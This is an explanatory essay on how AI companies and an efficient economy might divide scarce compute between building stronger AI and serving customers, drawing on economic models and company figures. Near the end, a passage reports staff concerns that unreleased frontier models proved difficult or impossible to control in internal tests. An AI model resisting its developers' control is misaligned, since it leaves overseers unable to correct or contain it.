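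The actual rent appears to be high, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. It reports that the first agreement was worth up to $15 billion a year. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, that would rent about 730,000 H100s for a year. Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was renting only part of Colossus 2.

SpaceX has also limited what it gives up. It plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so SpaceXAI could have more compute than it had before the deal. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can take the chips back if SpaceXAI finds a better use for them.

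A high bid can move chips from one rival to another, but an owner with AI ambitions of its own may refuse to sell. According to 华尔街见闻, Amodei also asked Meta for compute and Zuckerberg turned him down. Anthropic tells investors that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, compete with it and could put their own needs first.

Anthropic may not have used the rented chips for research. Customers got some of the benefit, because Anthropic raised the usage limits on its coding agent, Claude Code, and on the service other companies use to access its models when the first deal was announced in May. But Anthropic treats its compute as one pool, so the new chips might have served those customers directly, or they might have taken over research jobs and freed other chips to serve them.

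### Uses that are hard to separate

Inference can also be research, so a split between training and inference is misleading. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, even though its only purpose is to train a better model. Cloud providers can tell training from inference, as Gan notes, but they can't determine from that distinction what the inference is for. If a fifth of what looked like customer inference at OpenAI in 2025 had been used to make training data, the research share would have been 60% instead of 50%.

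Counting the chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's models would lower OpenAI's research share. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's published compute totals exclude these chips and estimates that including them would add around 25%, or at most 50%. All of this extra compute serves customers, so the research share for 2025 would fall from half to 40%, or to a third if the chips add 50%.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power. Customers' share of spending would overstate their share of computing power if Anthropic used its expensive short-term chips mainly to serve them, and understate it if Anthropic used those chips mainly for research.

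Internal AI agents may soon cause the largest errors in accounts of how companies divide their compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, a use that took 1% of a fixed amount of compute would take 64% after six months. Such fast growth can't last long, but an account even six months old could miss a large change in how compute is used.

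## What would an efficient economy do with scarce compute?

AI companies divide their chips according to budgets, contracts and sometimes who has influence with a founder. Economists compare such divisions with an efficient one, in which nobody could raise the total value of what the economy produces by moving a chip from one job to another.

If one more chip would add $5 an hour in drug research but only $3 in bookkeeping, an efficient economy would move chips from bookkeeping to drug research until the two figures were equal. They usually would become equal, because the first chips in any field go to its most promising problems and later ones go to less promising problems. An efficient economy would therefore rarely put all its chips into one use, however important.

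### Opportunity cost and comparative advantage

In that example, the $3 of bookkeeping is the opportunity cost of using the chip for drug research. This cost is easy to overlook because nobody sends a bill for it. If a company could have rented out its chip for $2.35 an hour, an hour-long experiment on that chip costs $2.35, though the company may think of it as free because it owns the chip.

Opportunity cost also explains why people hire others to do things they could do better themselves. Suppose an investor makes $600 an hour arranging deals and can type a letter in ten minutes. Her secretary needs twenty minutes, and his time would otherwise be worth $21 an hour. A letter costs $100 in lost deals if she types it and $7 if he does, so he should type it. Economists say she has an absolute advantage in typing, because she is faster, and he has a comparative advantage, because he gives up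 less to do it.

Somebody who is worse than everyone else at everything still has a comparative advantage in whatever they are least bad at. This is why some economists expect people to keep working even if AI surpasses them at every task.

### The doctor and the engineer

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics blogger Noah Smith, gives the best-known version of this argument. Suppose a certain amount of compute could provide either a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. Using the compute for the appointment would gain $800 over the human doctor but lose $2,000 of engineering, so the human should see the patient, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much.

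Now suppose the world builds many more chips. They are used for the most valuable engineering jobs first, until the next job is worth only $900. In a competitive market, the compute for an appointment would then rent for about $900. A patient who paid that for an AI appointment worth $1,000 would gain $100. If the human doctor charges $150 for an appointment worth $200, the patient gains only $50, so the patient chooses the AI. The doctor could win the patient back by charging less than $100. But once the next engineering job is worth less than $800, she couldn't compete even if she worked for free.

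The argument therefore depends on whether the next-best use of compute stays valuable as compute grows. Smith thinks it will, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI.

For decades, though, the value of the next-best use fell. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell gives what he calls a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing. If the price of a calculation halves every 18 months, so does the value of the least valuable use that people still pay for. Patel adds that the share of the economy spent on computing has shrunk even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. The recent rise in rental prices for H100 chips suggests that people are now finding new uses faster than manufacturers can supply chips. Alex Imas, the other economist in the interview, calls how fast people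 find new uses "the ultimate question" and says that economists lack the data to answer it.

In his 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith says he meant only that it was possible for people to always have good jobs, though many readers took him to be promising it. He says one reason to expect that outcome would be a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. He now describes the essay as a case for some restriction of this sort. That is a much weaker claim than a promise, since the good outcome may depend on a law that nobody has passed.

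### Building more AI instead

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, the blogger Steve Newman objects that the supply of AI isn't fixed. He imagines a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth, and asks why this overlord would spend anything on keeping people alive and working when he could put it all into "fabs fabs fabs", meaning chip factories. Farmland could hold solar panels, and the electricity that lights homes could power construction robots. Smith compares uses of the chips that exist, which is the right comparison for next week. Over several decades, it matters more to compare uses of everything that could go into making more chips, as Newman does.

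Smith answers that energy can't easily be turned into compute. He cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman replies that the world would still build the factories, or build more of the previous kind, and Smith agrees. By the end, both accept that people would have plenty of work if nature or the law limited the growth of AI, and that otherwise people might need another way to get a share of the wealth. Newman doesn't expect a serious natural limit, but the current shortages of memory, advanced chip production and grid connections suggest that there is one for at least the next few years.

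Newman's objection also suggests that the owners of AGI-level systems might use a good part of their compute for another ambitious project, expanding the supply of compute.

His earlier essay, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, raises more practical problems. Few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI had a better success rate, and an AI might finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) formalizes a similar point. Suppose a job has three steps and a person is cheaper at the middle one. It may still cost less overall to let the AI do all three, because then somebody has to check only the end result, not the work at each handover. This can be true however large the person's advantage is, if the neighbouring steps have suitable costs. Comparing an AI and a person one task at a time, as in the doctor example,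 can therefore give the wrong answer.

### A positive wage can be very low

Comparative advantage guarantees that a person can do something useful, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that comparative advantage leaves open how many jobs there will be, what they will pay and who will get the gains.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay published by Epoch AI, shows how wages could collapse. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

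output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labour, both human and AI, K is capital such as buildings and machines, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of 1,000^(0.6 + 0.3 − 1), or about 0.5, so technology would have to double to keep wages where they were.

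Barnett thinks technology could easily do more than that for many years, since AI would speed up research. But he expects innovation to eventually reach physical limits, after which people and AI would compete for land and energy. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He stresses that people could still live well on dividends or public benefits.

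The economics site Econlib defended the more hopeful view in May 2026, partly by arguing that chips are approaching atomic limits. It estimates that transistors can become only about 140 times denser. But the world could still build more chips, even if each one can do only so much. Econlib also reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in two years. Chips improve far more slowly than that, so much of the gain must have come from software.

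### Restrepo's model

These arguments compare one job with another. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models a whole economy that has to divide its compute among every kind of work. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) For each kind of work,

work done = human labour + compute used ÷ α

where α is the compute needed to do what one person does. The compute used across all kinds of work can't exceed Q, the economy's total stock.

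Restrepo says an economy has AGI when α is finite for every kind of work, even if it is enormous for some. He expects that enough compute could match even the work of a therapist, though perhaps at a price nobody would pay. For physical work, he treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy that controls machines. He also assumes that Q grows without limit, that doubling every kind of work doubles output, and that markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of compute are paid what they add to output.

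The model depends on a distinction between two kinds of work. Work is a *bottleneck* if output can keep growing only if the amount of that work grows without limit or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo suggests food, shelter, energy, deliveries, science and national security as examples. Work is *supplementary* if output can keep growing while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

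Restrepo proves that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did some kinds, the amount they did would stay the same while AI's work grew with the stock of chips. The human work would hold back everything else, so adding to it would become more and more valuable, until a chip did more good there than anywhere else.

### A two-task example

Suppose the economy needs only engineering and dispatching, the job of planning deliveries, and that

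output = √(engineering × dispatching)

In a simple example, engineering and dispatching are both bottlenecks, and each of 100 people can do one unit of either. An AI needs one chip to replace a person in engineering and four to replace a person in dispatching. People therefore have a comparative advantage in dispatching, where each person saves four chips instead of one.

| Total chips | Chips in engineering | Chips in dispatching | Output | Wage per person | Workers' share of output |
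|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 20,000 | 19,600 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

Between 100 and 400 chips, the economy works as Smith describes. The AI does all the engineering, people do all the dispatching, and wages rise because more engineering makes dispatching more valuable. Above 400 chips, an extra chip adds more in dispatching than in engineering, so the AI starts dispatching too.

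From then on, output depends on chips in a very simple way. Each dispatcher does the work of four chips, so the 100 people count as 400 chips, and the economy in effect has Q + 400 chips to divide. The best division puts half of them into each task. That produces (Q + 400) ÷ 2 units of engineering and, at four chips per unit, (Q + 400) ÷ 8 units of dispatching. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

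output = (Q + 400) ÷ 4

Output is now linear in compute, so every extra chip adds 0.25 to it, whether the thousandth or the millionth. Total output is the sum of what people and chips each contribute, whereas before, each multiplied the other's value.

The wage stops rising at 1 because the four chips that could replace a dispatcher produce 1, and an employer would never pay her more than that. Restrepo shows more generally that, in the long run, nobody can earn more than the value of the compute needed to replace them in the most compute-hungry work they can do. As compute grows and wages don't, labour's share of output falls towards zero.

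Restrepo's formula also assumes that enough lower-quality work can replace higher-quality work. In Smith's example, an AI appointment is worth five human ones, so if the compute for it costs $900, the doctor could earn up to $180 under the formula. That is right if five ordinary appointments can replace one excellent one. If the patient wants only one appointment, the doctor has to charge less than $100. Newman's point about surgeons is a reason to think the lower figure would often apply.

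### Why AI wouldn't keep to the grandest work

Restrepo's model doesn't show that most work is supplementary, and it gives no special priority to grand projects such as fusion power and asteroid defence. He does raise the possibility that "much of today's work may not be essential for future growth". In a popular version of these ideas, AI works on those grand projects while people do everything else. Lichtenberg (2026) presents Restrepo's paper in roughly this way in the Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, saying that most human work isn't important enough to be worth replacing.

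In the two-task economy, almost half of the 39,600 chips go to dispatching. If the AI had done only engineering when there were 3,600 chips, output would have been 600 instead of 1,000, and moving one chip to dispatching would have added nine times as much output as it took away. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include delivering goods and policing the streets. An economy that needs more of all the things he lists has to spend compute on each of them.

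This is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage, since the people in the example still do the work in which they save the most compute. As Restrepo points out, the principle doesn't require both sides to specialise completely. AI is like a very large country trading with a very small one, where the large country usually makes both goods and its costs set the price.

AI could also take over supplementary work if it needs little enough compute to do it. Suppose the economy also has ten musicians who can't do any other work and who each add 0.6 to output. If an AI needs four chips to match a musician, those chips would add 1.0 elsewhere, so the musicians keep their jobs and each earn 0.6. If it needs only two chips, which would add 0.5 elsewhere, AI takes over the music as well.

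The results so far describe a distant limit. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 calculations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so all the world's computers would equal somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The years just after the first AGI-level systems appear would look more like what he calls a compute-binding transition, in which the methods exist but there aren't enough chips to run them. In that case, AI takes over the tasks of each group of workers in order, starting with those that need the least compute. Engineering came first in the example only because it took one chip and dispatching took four. If engineering took four and dispatching took one, AI would start with dispatching and people would do the engineering.

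This is probably the model's most useful lesson about scarce compute. Importance matters, but so does the compute each task needs, and a humdrum job that AI can do very cheaply may get chips before a great one that it can do only at huge expense. (In an extension of the model, an efficient economy also sets aside some of its compute for science.)

### Disputed assumptions

Restrepo's result depends heavily on bottlenecks existing. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to his paper, describes a type of economy in which every task is supplementary, so output can grow forever as long as any one kind of work does. If output in the two-task example were the sum of engineering and dispatching instead of the square root of their product, every chip would go to engineering forever and the popular story would be right. So the question is whether a huge amount of one thing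 can make up for a lack of another. That seems unlikely for food and electricity, but it's unclear for many services.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt Restrepo's assumption that compute would keep growing. They cite an estimate that even if the cost of automation halved every year, people would still be worth employing for decades on some visual tasks that computers can already do. If AI remains that expensive in enough fields, investors may see no reason to keep adding chips, and the economy may never reach Restrepo's limit. Scarce materials such as rare earths could also limit growth, however much compute there is.

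They are less sure than Restrepo that workers would gain. His proof compares a world with AGI to one with no AI at all. He argues that workers as a group can't lose, because some of them could always leave and produce things the old way for the same pay. But today's economy is already partly automated, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Restrepo also concedes that the proof fails if the workers who leave have to compete with AI for land or energy.

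### If AI can't do some of the physical work

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) drops the assumption that enough compute can replace any worker. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room or picking up an egg. Bara therefore lets α be far higher for physical work than for cognitive work, and infinite for some physical bottlenecks.

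Suppose that dispatching in the two-task economy means driving the vans, which no number of chips can do. With 39,600 chips, output is then about 1,990 instead of 10,000. But workers still receive half of it, and each earns about 10 instead of 1. The value of an extra chip also keeps falling, because 100 times more compute produces only ten times more output. The best use of compute might be to find a way around the bottleneck, for example by designing better robots.

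If physical work is very expensive for AI but not impossible, people keep this advantage only for a time. Bara's numerical example makes physical work ten million times more compute-hungry than cognitive work and has compute grow by about 22% a year. AI starts on the physical work about 81 years after it has taken over all the cognitive work. If compute instead kept growing 3.3 times a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has done since 2022, the gap would be between 13 and 14 years. (The calendar dates in the example mean little, because Bara seems to use the world's computing capacity per second as if it were a yearly total.)

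*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead assigns people the work whose results nobody can measure, and machines the rest. Pay for measurable work falls towards the cost of compute, while pay for unmeasurable work rises with the economy until someone works out how to measure it.

### What the models leave out

In Restrepo's competitive economy, no buyer or seller is large enough to affect prices, and each chip goes to the use that adds the most output. Real owners of compute often have market power. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) allows for some of it by letting each producer charge a monopoly price:

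price = cost × ε ÷ (ε − 1)

where ε measures how readily customers switch to other products. If ε is 5, the price is 25% above cost. If it is 2, the price is twice the cost. Higher prices mean fewer sales, so producers as a whole use less compute than they efficiently would. If every producer adds the same percentage, the division of chips between products may still be about right. But if a drug sells at twice its cost and a bookkeeping service at 25% above, the market will tend to supply too little of the drug.

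Rivalry can also make a company's gains larger than society's. Suppose an hour of compute would earn a company $5, of which $4 is business taken from a competitor. The company counts the full $5, but society gains only about $1. If another use would earn $3 without taking business from anyone, the company will still choose the first use, even though the second is better for society. An owner of compute may also refuse to sell it to a rival, as Meta reportedly refused Anthropic.

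Even without monopolies or rivals, a market allocates compute according to what people can pay. Suppose the same compute could either find a treatment that would save 100 people who can pay $10 each or make a film for one rich customer who will pay $2,000. The compute would go to the film, which would bring in $1,000 more. Restrepo's model can't represent this choice because it combines everything people want into a single measure of output, as if the economy had only one consumer.

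The problem would get worse as labour's share of income fell, since the owners of compute would receive most of the income and their wishes would increasingly determine how the chips were used. Smith mentions a precedent from the late nineteenth century, when much of India's land was used to grow cash crops for distant buyers. This is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions of people.

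## Would companies build stronger AI or sell what they have?

An efficient economy would spread its chips over many kinds of work, but a company with the first AGI-level systems would choose between using them to build stronger AI and selling their labour to customers. It would surely do some of each. People disagree about the proportions, and about which use would get the next chip when there weren't enough for both.

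### The case for building

The most detailed forecast that puts research first is Dean's, made in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. He divides a leading company's compute as follows.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Data generation | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
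| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Average compute, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 15 million |

Capability research, which is the first four rows apart from a little safety work, rises from 65% to 83% of the company's compute. Customers still get far more compute than before because the company has sixty times as many chips. Their use grows from roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 2 million in late 2027. Compute for experiments grows much faster, from 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than 5 million.

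Dean reasons that AI would make research labour cheap, so the supply of chips for testing ideas would limit research. In the last quarter of 2027, 6% of the company's compute is enough to run 600,000 AI researchers at 430 tokens per second each. Each researcher has about nine H100-equivalents for experiments. If the company doubled the number of researchers and ran the new ones on chips taken from experiments, each would have fewer than four. So Dean keeps the share for running researchers at 6% and lets the compute for experiments grow.

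He expects the company to free up some of these chips by selling less than it could. Its newest models speed up its own research so much that it delays releasing them. In 2027 it also keeps refining the model it trained in 2026 instead of starting a large new one.

Dean calls this part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast", but he was more confident about how many chips the world would make. The 2027 figures also depend on the scenario's fast progress, in which AI speeds up research fourfold early in the year and 2,000-fold by the end.

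A company that cared only about profit might still favour research. Suppose a developer earns $50,000 a year from each chip that serves customers, and moves 100,000 of those chips to research for a year. It loses $5 billion in sales. If it has two million chips serving customers the following year, the research pays for itself once it raises earnings per chip by $2,500, or 5%. The developer pays for research with today's chips and collects the benefit on next year's larger fleet. If rivals caught up after three months, though, the improvement would have to be 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

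Gains of that size seem plausible. In an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that a new generation of models can be more capable and three times cheaper to serve, and that even consumers switch to it immediately. According to the summary, Anthropic won't let its compute for model development fall below a set minimum, even if that makes it harder to serve customers.

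### How the forecast compares with events

Dean's forecasts of total computing power have been fairly accurate. He expected the leading company to use an average of one million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.74 million over that year. He expected the world to have 18 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. His spending figures have been too low. For 2026, he gives $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another, while OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion.

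His division of compute in 2024 is harder to check, because it depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI used reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. The reports also put research compute at $1 billion, but OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024.

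| Use in 2024 | Dean's estimate | OpenAI's reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 44% |
| Other research, including data generation | 25% | 29% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 26% |
| Monitoring | 2% | No separate figure |

On these labels Dean was roughly right. But outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, and a narrower definition of training gives a much smaller share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count only the final runs that produced released models. Those cost about $500 million, or 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. The rest of the research money went on trial runs, data generation, unreleased models and other exploration. Denain and Wu also found that final runs took only 12% of research and development compute at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers.

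Dean's 40% looks high, even though it covers more than the runs that produced released models. He lists two big jobs for 2024, one using 100,000 H100s for four months and the other using 100,000 for two and a half. Together they would use 22% of the year's chip time, about half of what he assigns to training. If much of the rest was really small-scale testing, experiments already took far more than 4% in 2024, and a rise to 35% would be a smaller change than it seems. Part of the gap may also come from measuring money instead of calculations, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does.

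The evidence since then differs between OpenAI and Anthropic. Dean expected customers' share to fall to 30% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. At OpenAI it rose to about half in 2025, although Epoch AI projected that the company's spending on research compute would also grow, from about $5 billion to $9 billion. At Anthropic, paying customers took at most 27% in the first half of 2026.

These figures don't yet test Dean's main prediction. He expects the big shift only in 2027, when AI takes over most of the research.

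### The case for selling

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the opposing case in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They begin with the sources of past economic growth. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private research and development (R&D). About half came from giving workers more machines, buildings and other capital. The rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

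Erdil and Barnett then ask which kind of work would be most valuable to expand. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. For labour in general, it is about 0.6 in the United States, and they put it at about a fifth of that for R&D. So 10% more labour of every kind would raise output by about 6%, while 10% more R&D would raise it by a little over 1%. They also consider the case where R&D drives all productivity growth beyond what extra capital explains, which would put its elasticity at about 0.3, still half that of labour.

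A company also keeps only part of what its research is worth, because others can copy the results. For example, Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to imitate it.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI would master research before ordinary jobs. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others include handling toxic materials, using electron microscopes and directing studies. An AI that could do all of these tasks could probably do most other jobs too, and employers spend about 20 times more on labour in general than on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett therefore advise AI companies to build agents that can use office software and do standard white-collar work. They expect such agents to earn more than a model that reasons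 like a Nobel laureate but can only assist researchers.

Erdil and Barnett agree with Dean that experiments would become the limit on AI research. Dean concludes that the company would give experiments more chips, but Erdil and Barnett conclude that research would soon slow down until somebody built more chips, which would take AI workers throughout the chip industry and its suppliers. Both could be right, since a company might put a third of its compute into experiments because progress was hard to get any other way.

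### Why research might still come first

The growth figures describe a whole country over 34 years, so they are a poor guide to what one AI company would gain from a better model. Much of that gain could come from taking competitors' customers, which would add little to national output but a great deal to the company's revenue.

The medical scientist is also a poor stand-in for an AI researcher, whose experiments run on computers and need no microscopes or toxic materials. AI research isn't purely abstract reasoning, because it requires long-term planning and good judgment about which ideas to try, but a system could do it without handling physical objects.

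Cost could also push the first AGI-level systems towards research. An AI worker that cost $235 an hour would be too expensive for bookkeeping, but it could still save money if it replaced a researcher who costs $1 million a year, or about $500 an hour for 2,000 hours of work.

Small differences in ability matter more in research than in most jobs, since one excellent idea can be worth more than a thousand decent ones. Mistakes also do less harm in research than in a job like surgery, because a laboratory can try a hundred bad ideas to find a good one. AI companies also know AI research better than any other job, have detailed records of how their own staff do it, and need fewer permits to automate it than a hospital would need to automate nursing.

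Most of these points apply to AI research, not research in general. An owner could accept everything Erdil and Barnett say about medical scientists and still use its first expensive AI workers to build stronger AI.

### Paying for the next chips

A company has to pay for its chips, whatever it uses them for. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose to $17 billion. At that rate, its commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for compute, equal 13 years of revenue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, about 15% of the commitments. Investors can supply more, but only if they expect the sales to come. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise treats the promise of economic value as necessary to justify the investment needed for further growth.

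Dean's forecast takes this into account. In 2027, his leading company uses about $20 billion of compute to serve customers and earns $140 billion, or $7 for each dollar. That revenue covers its entire compute bill. The ratio looks plausible, since Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply at least $6.70, though some of its revenue may come from chips that cloud companies pay for. Dean's 2026 revenue forecast of $45 billion also looks reasonable, as Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months.

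So a company could cut customers' share of its compute to 13% and still cover its costs, as long as they kept paying such prices. But a rival might sell them something better. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's sales suffered in the third quarter because its models had fallen behind competitors' in practical quality. Even so, sales grew by about 45% in three months. He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. On that reading, Anthropic needs research to protect the sales that fund it.

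Sales pressure can also cut research short. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this was probably because a larger run would have taken more time in a very competitive market. It adds that GPT-5's total compute, including experiments, was probably larger than GPT-4.5's.

Research could cost companies more in lost sales if demand for inference outgrows supply. The growth rates in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* give a rough idea of how much inference the world could supply in 2030. In the latest year, the amount of arithmetic the chips could do grew 2.6 times, and the number of long, agent-like requests they could handle grew 4.6 times. If those rates lasted from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, the chips could do about 46 times as much arithmetic and handle about 450 times as many of these requests. Demand that grew fivefold a year would grow 625 times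 over the same period, and Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth in demand is twice that rate.

If demand for tokens exceeded supply, the price would rise until some buyers gave up. Epoch AI expects those willing to pay to bid up the price of the best models, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. Each chip a company kept for research would then cost it more in lost revenue. Any of these rates might change within four years, and a large improvement in efficiency could reverse the result.

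### Balancing training and inference

Training and inference can partly replace each other, which gives another way to work out how much compute each should get. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the rule of thumb that a developer can get answers of the same quality with about ten times more training compute and ten times less inference compute. For instance, the developer can train a small model on far more text than usual, until it matches a larger model that takes more compute to run.

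In the simplest case, for a given quality of answer and a given number of users,

training compute × inference compute = a constant

Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, or 101 in all. If it used 10 units for training instead, it would need only 10 for inference, or 20 in all, and users would notice no difference. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so an even split uses the least compute.

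The exchange may not be one for one. Suppose that 1% more training saves r% of inference. At the cheapest division, a little more training costs exactly as much as it saves, which means

training compute = r × inference compute

If r is 2, a company with 300 units of compute should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. If it used 150 for each, it could get the same quality with about 283 units by shifting some compute from inference to training. A company should use ten times as much compute for training as for inference only if r is 10, and Epoch AI finds no evidence of a trade-off that lopsided. It therefore expects training and inference compute to stay within a factor of ten of each other.

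When the exchange is one for one, the formula also implies that more sales justify more training. If four times as many people use a model, the company should double the computing power it uses for both training and inference, because each efficiency gain saves money on four times as many answers.

The balance between training and inference no longer holds once further training can't reduce the compute needed to run a model. Inference can then take almost all the compute if demand is high enough. A company may also train too much or too little because it misjudges how many customers it will have. Falling chip prices favour inference too, because it happens after training.

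A more basic limitation of the formula, for the choice between building and selling, is that it counts as training only the compute used to make the model that the company will run. Most research compute goes to other things. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final training runs, $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on all research and development. The formula compares the first two amounts, and inference was almost four times as large. OpenAI's even split between research and inference in 2025 looks like the predicted balance, but the research share includes more than final training runs, so the match may be a coincidence.

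Inference also includes running AI researchers. Ord distinguishes inference for outside customers from inference within a laboratory's own training programme, but the formula treats them alike, so a company with a million AI researchers and no customers could still follow it.

### Keeping the best models inside

A company might also decide that its best model is too dangerous to sell. In November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report based on more than two dozen sources. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and the sources said these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want to stop training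 new models altogether.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The company had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Some employees told Mills that they fear executives will put profits first.

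This debate is about safety, but its outcome would affect where the chips go. If a company can't sell access to its best model, customers would pay less for its compute, and research becomes the obvious use, though the company could also give the chips to customers of its older models. If staff persuaded the company to stop training, research would lose chips too. Worry about the same models could therefore raise or lower research's share, depending on whether the company thinks the danger is in releasing them or building them.

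A company could earn money from a model without releasing it. Mills describes how companies might offer outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as business, science and mathematics. For example, a company could have its strongest model design a drug or check a bank's software, and charge for the result. It would then be using its chips to serve customers who couldn't use the model directly.

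Anthropic has already used a model this way for its own work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, then the company's top model. Staff used both models heavily for coding, agent work and data generation, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

That resembles Dean's scenario, in which a company keeps its newest models for research. But Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell. Model 2 also improved on Mythos by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6, so holding it back may have cost Anthropic little in sales.

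### Telling the two views apart

Dean's view and Erdil and Barnett's lead to different expectations about what companies will do once AI can handle most research work.

| What to watch | If building comes first | If selling comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who want more than they can get | The company leaves them waiting | The company moves chips to serve them |
| A new model that is safe to release | Staff use it for months before customers do | It goes on sale quickly |
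| A long delay in new chips | The company tightens customers' limits | The company cuts experiments |
| Where automation spreads first | AI research | Ordinary jobs in many industries |

Customers' share of compute can fall without any customer losing service. Suppose customers use 30 of a company's 100 chips, and a new model does the same work with a third of the compute. They now need only 10 chips. If the company gives the other 20 to research, customers' share falls to 10%, below the 13% in Dean's forecast. A falling share would be stronger evidence that the company was favoring research over customers if prices also rose and customers kept running into their usage limits.

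A delay in new chips would probably be the best test of a company's priorities, because fast-growing budgets otherwise let it avoid choosing. If a large data centre opened six months late, the company would have to cut something. Rao's remarks suggest that Anthropic would protect at least a minimum level of model development, so a lot depends on how high that minimum is.

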